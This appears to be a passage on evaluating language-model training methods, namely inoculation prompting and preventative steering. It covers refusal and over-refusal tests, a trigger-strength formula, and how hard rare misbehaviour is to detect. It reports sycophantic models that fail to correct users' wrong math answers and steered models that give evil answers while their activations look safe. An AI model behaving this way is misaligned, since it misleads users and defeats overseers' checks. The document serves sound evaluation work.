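Tests of refusal should also include the comparison with the original model, and should measure at least how often the model fulfils harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Measuring the response to harmful requests requires more than one benchmark, because benchmark results differed so much on the sycophancy data.

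For unwanted traits, the developer should test with the training system prompt, with the vector restored, and with prompts that resemble the training data in format or subject. Some prompts elicit a trait even from the original model, so Riché and colleagues propose subtracting that effect:

trigger strength = (trait with the cue − trait with a neutral prompt) in the trained model − (the same difference) in the original model

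Suppose a cue raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 20% in the trained model and from 1% to 5% in the original. The trigger strength is then 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points.

Detecting rare behaviour requires many different questions. A model with a 1% chance of misbehaving on each of 300 independent questions will still pass all of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean result doesn't rule out a 1% rate.

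A model can also lack an unwanted trait and still not behave correctly. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on mathematics problems where the user proposes a wrong answer. Inoculated models rarely corrected the user, so a score that counted only agreement would have missed the failure. A test for sycophancy should check that the model rejects the user's wrong answer and gives the correct one.

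Finally, the developer shouldn't use the training vector to judge whether training worked. In the main experiment by Grant and colleagues, the steered model gave far more evil answers than the original, but it would look safer if judged by how far its activations point along the "evil" vector. Inoculation prompting also changes the activations, but it doesn't push them directly along a chosen vector, so this kind of check remains more independent. After preventative steering, a developer has to rely on the model's answers or on a detector built without the vector.
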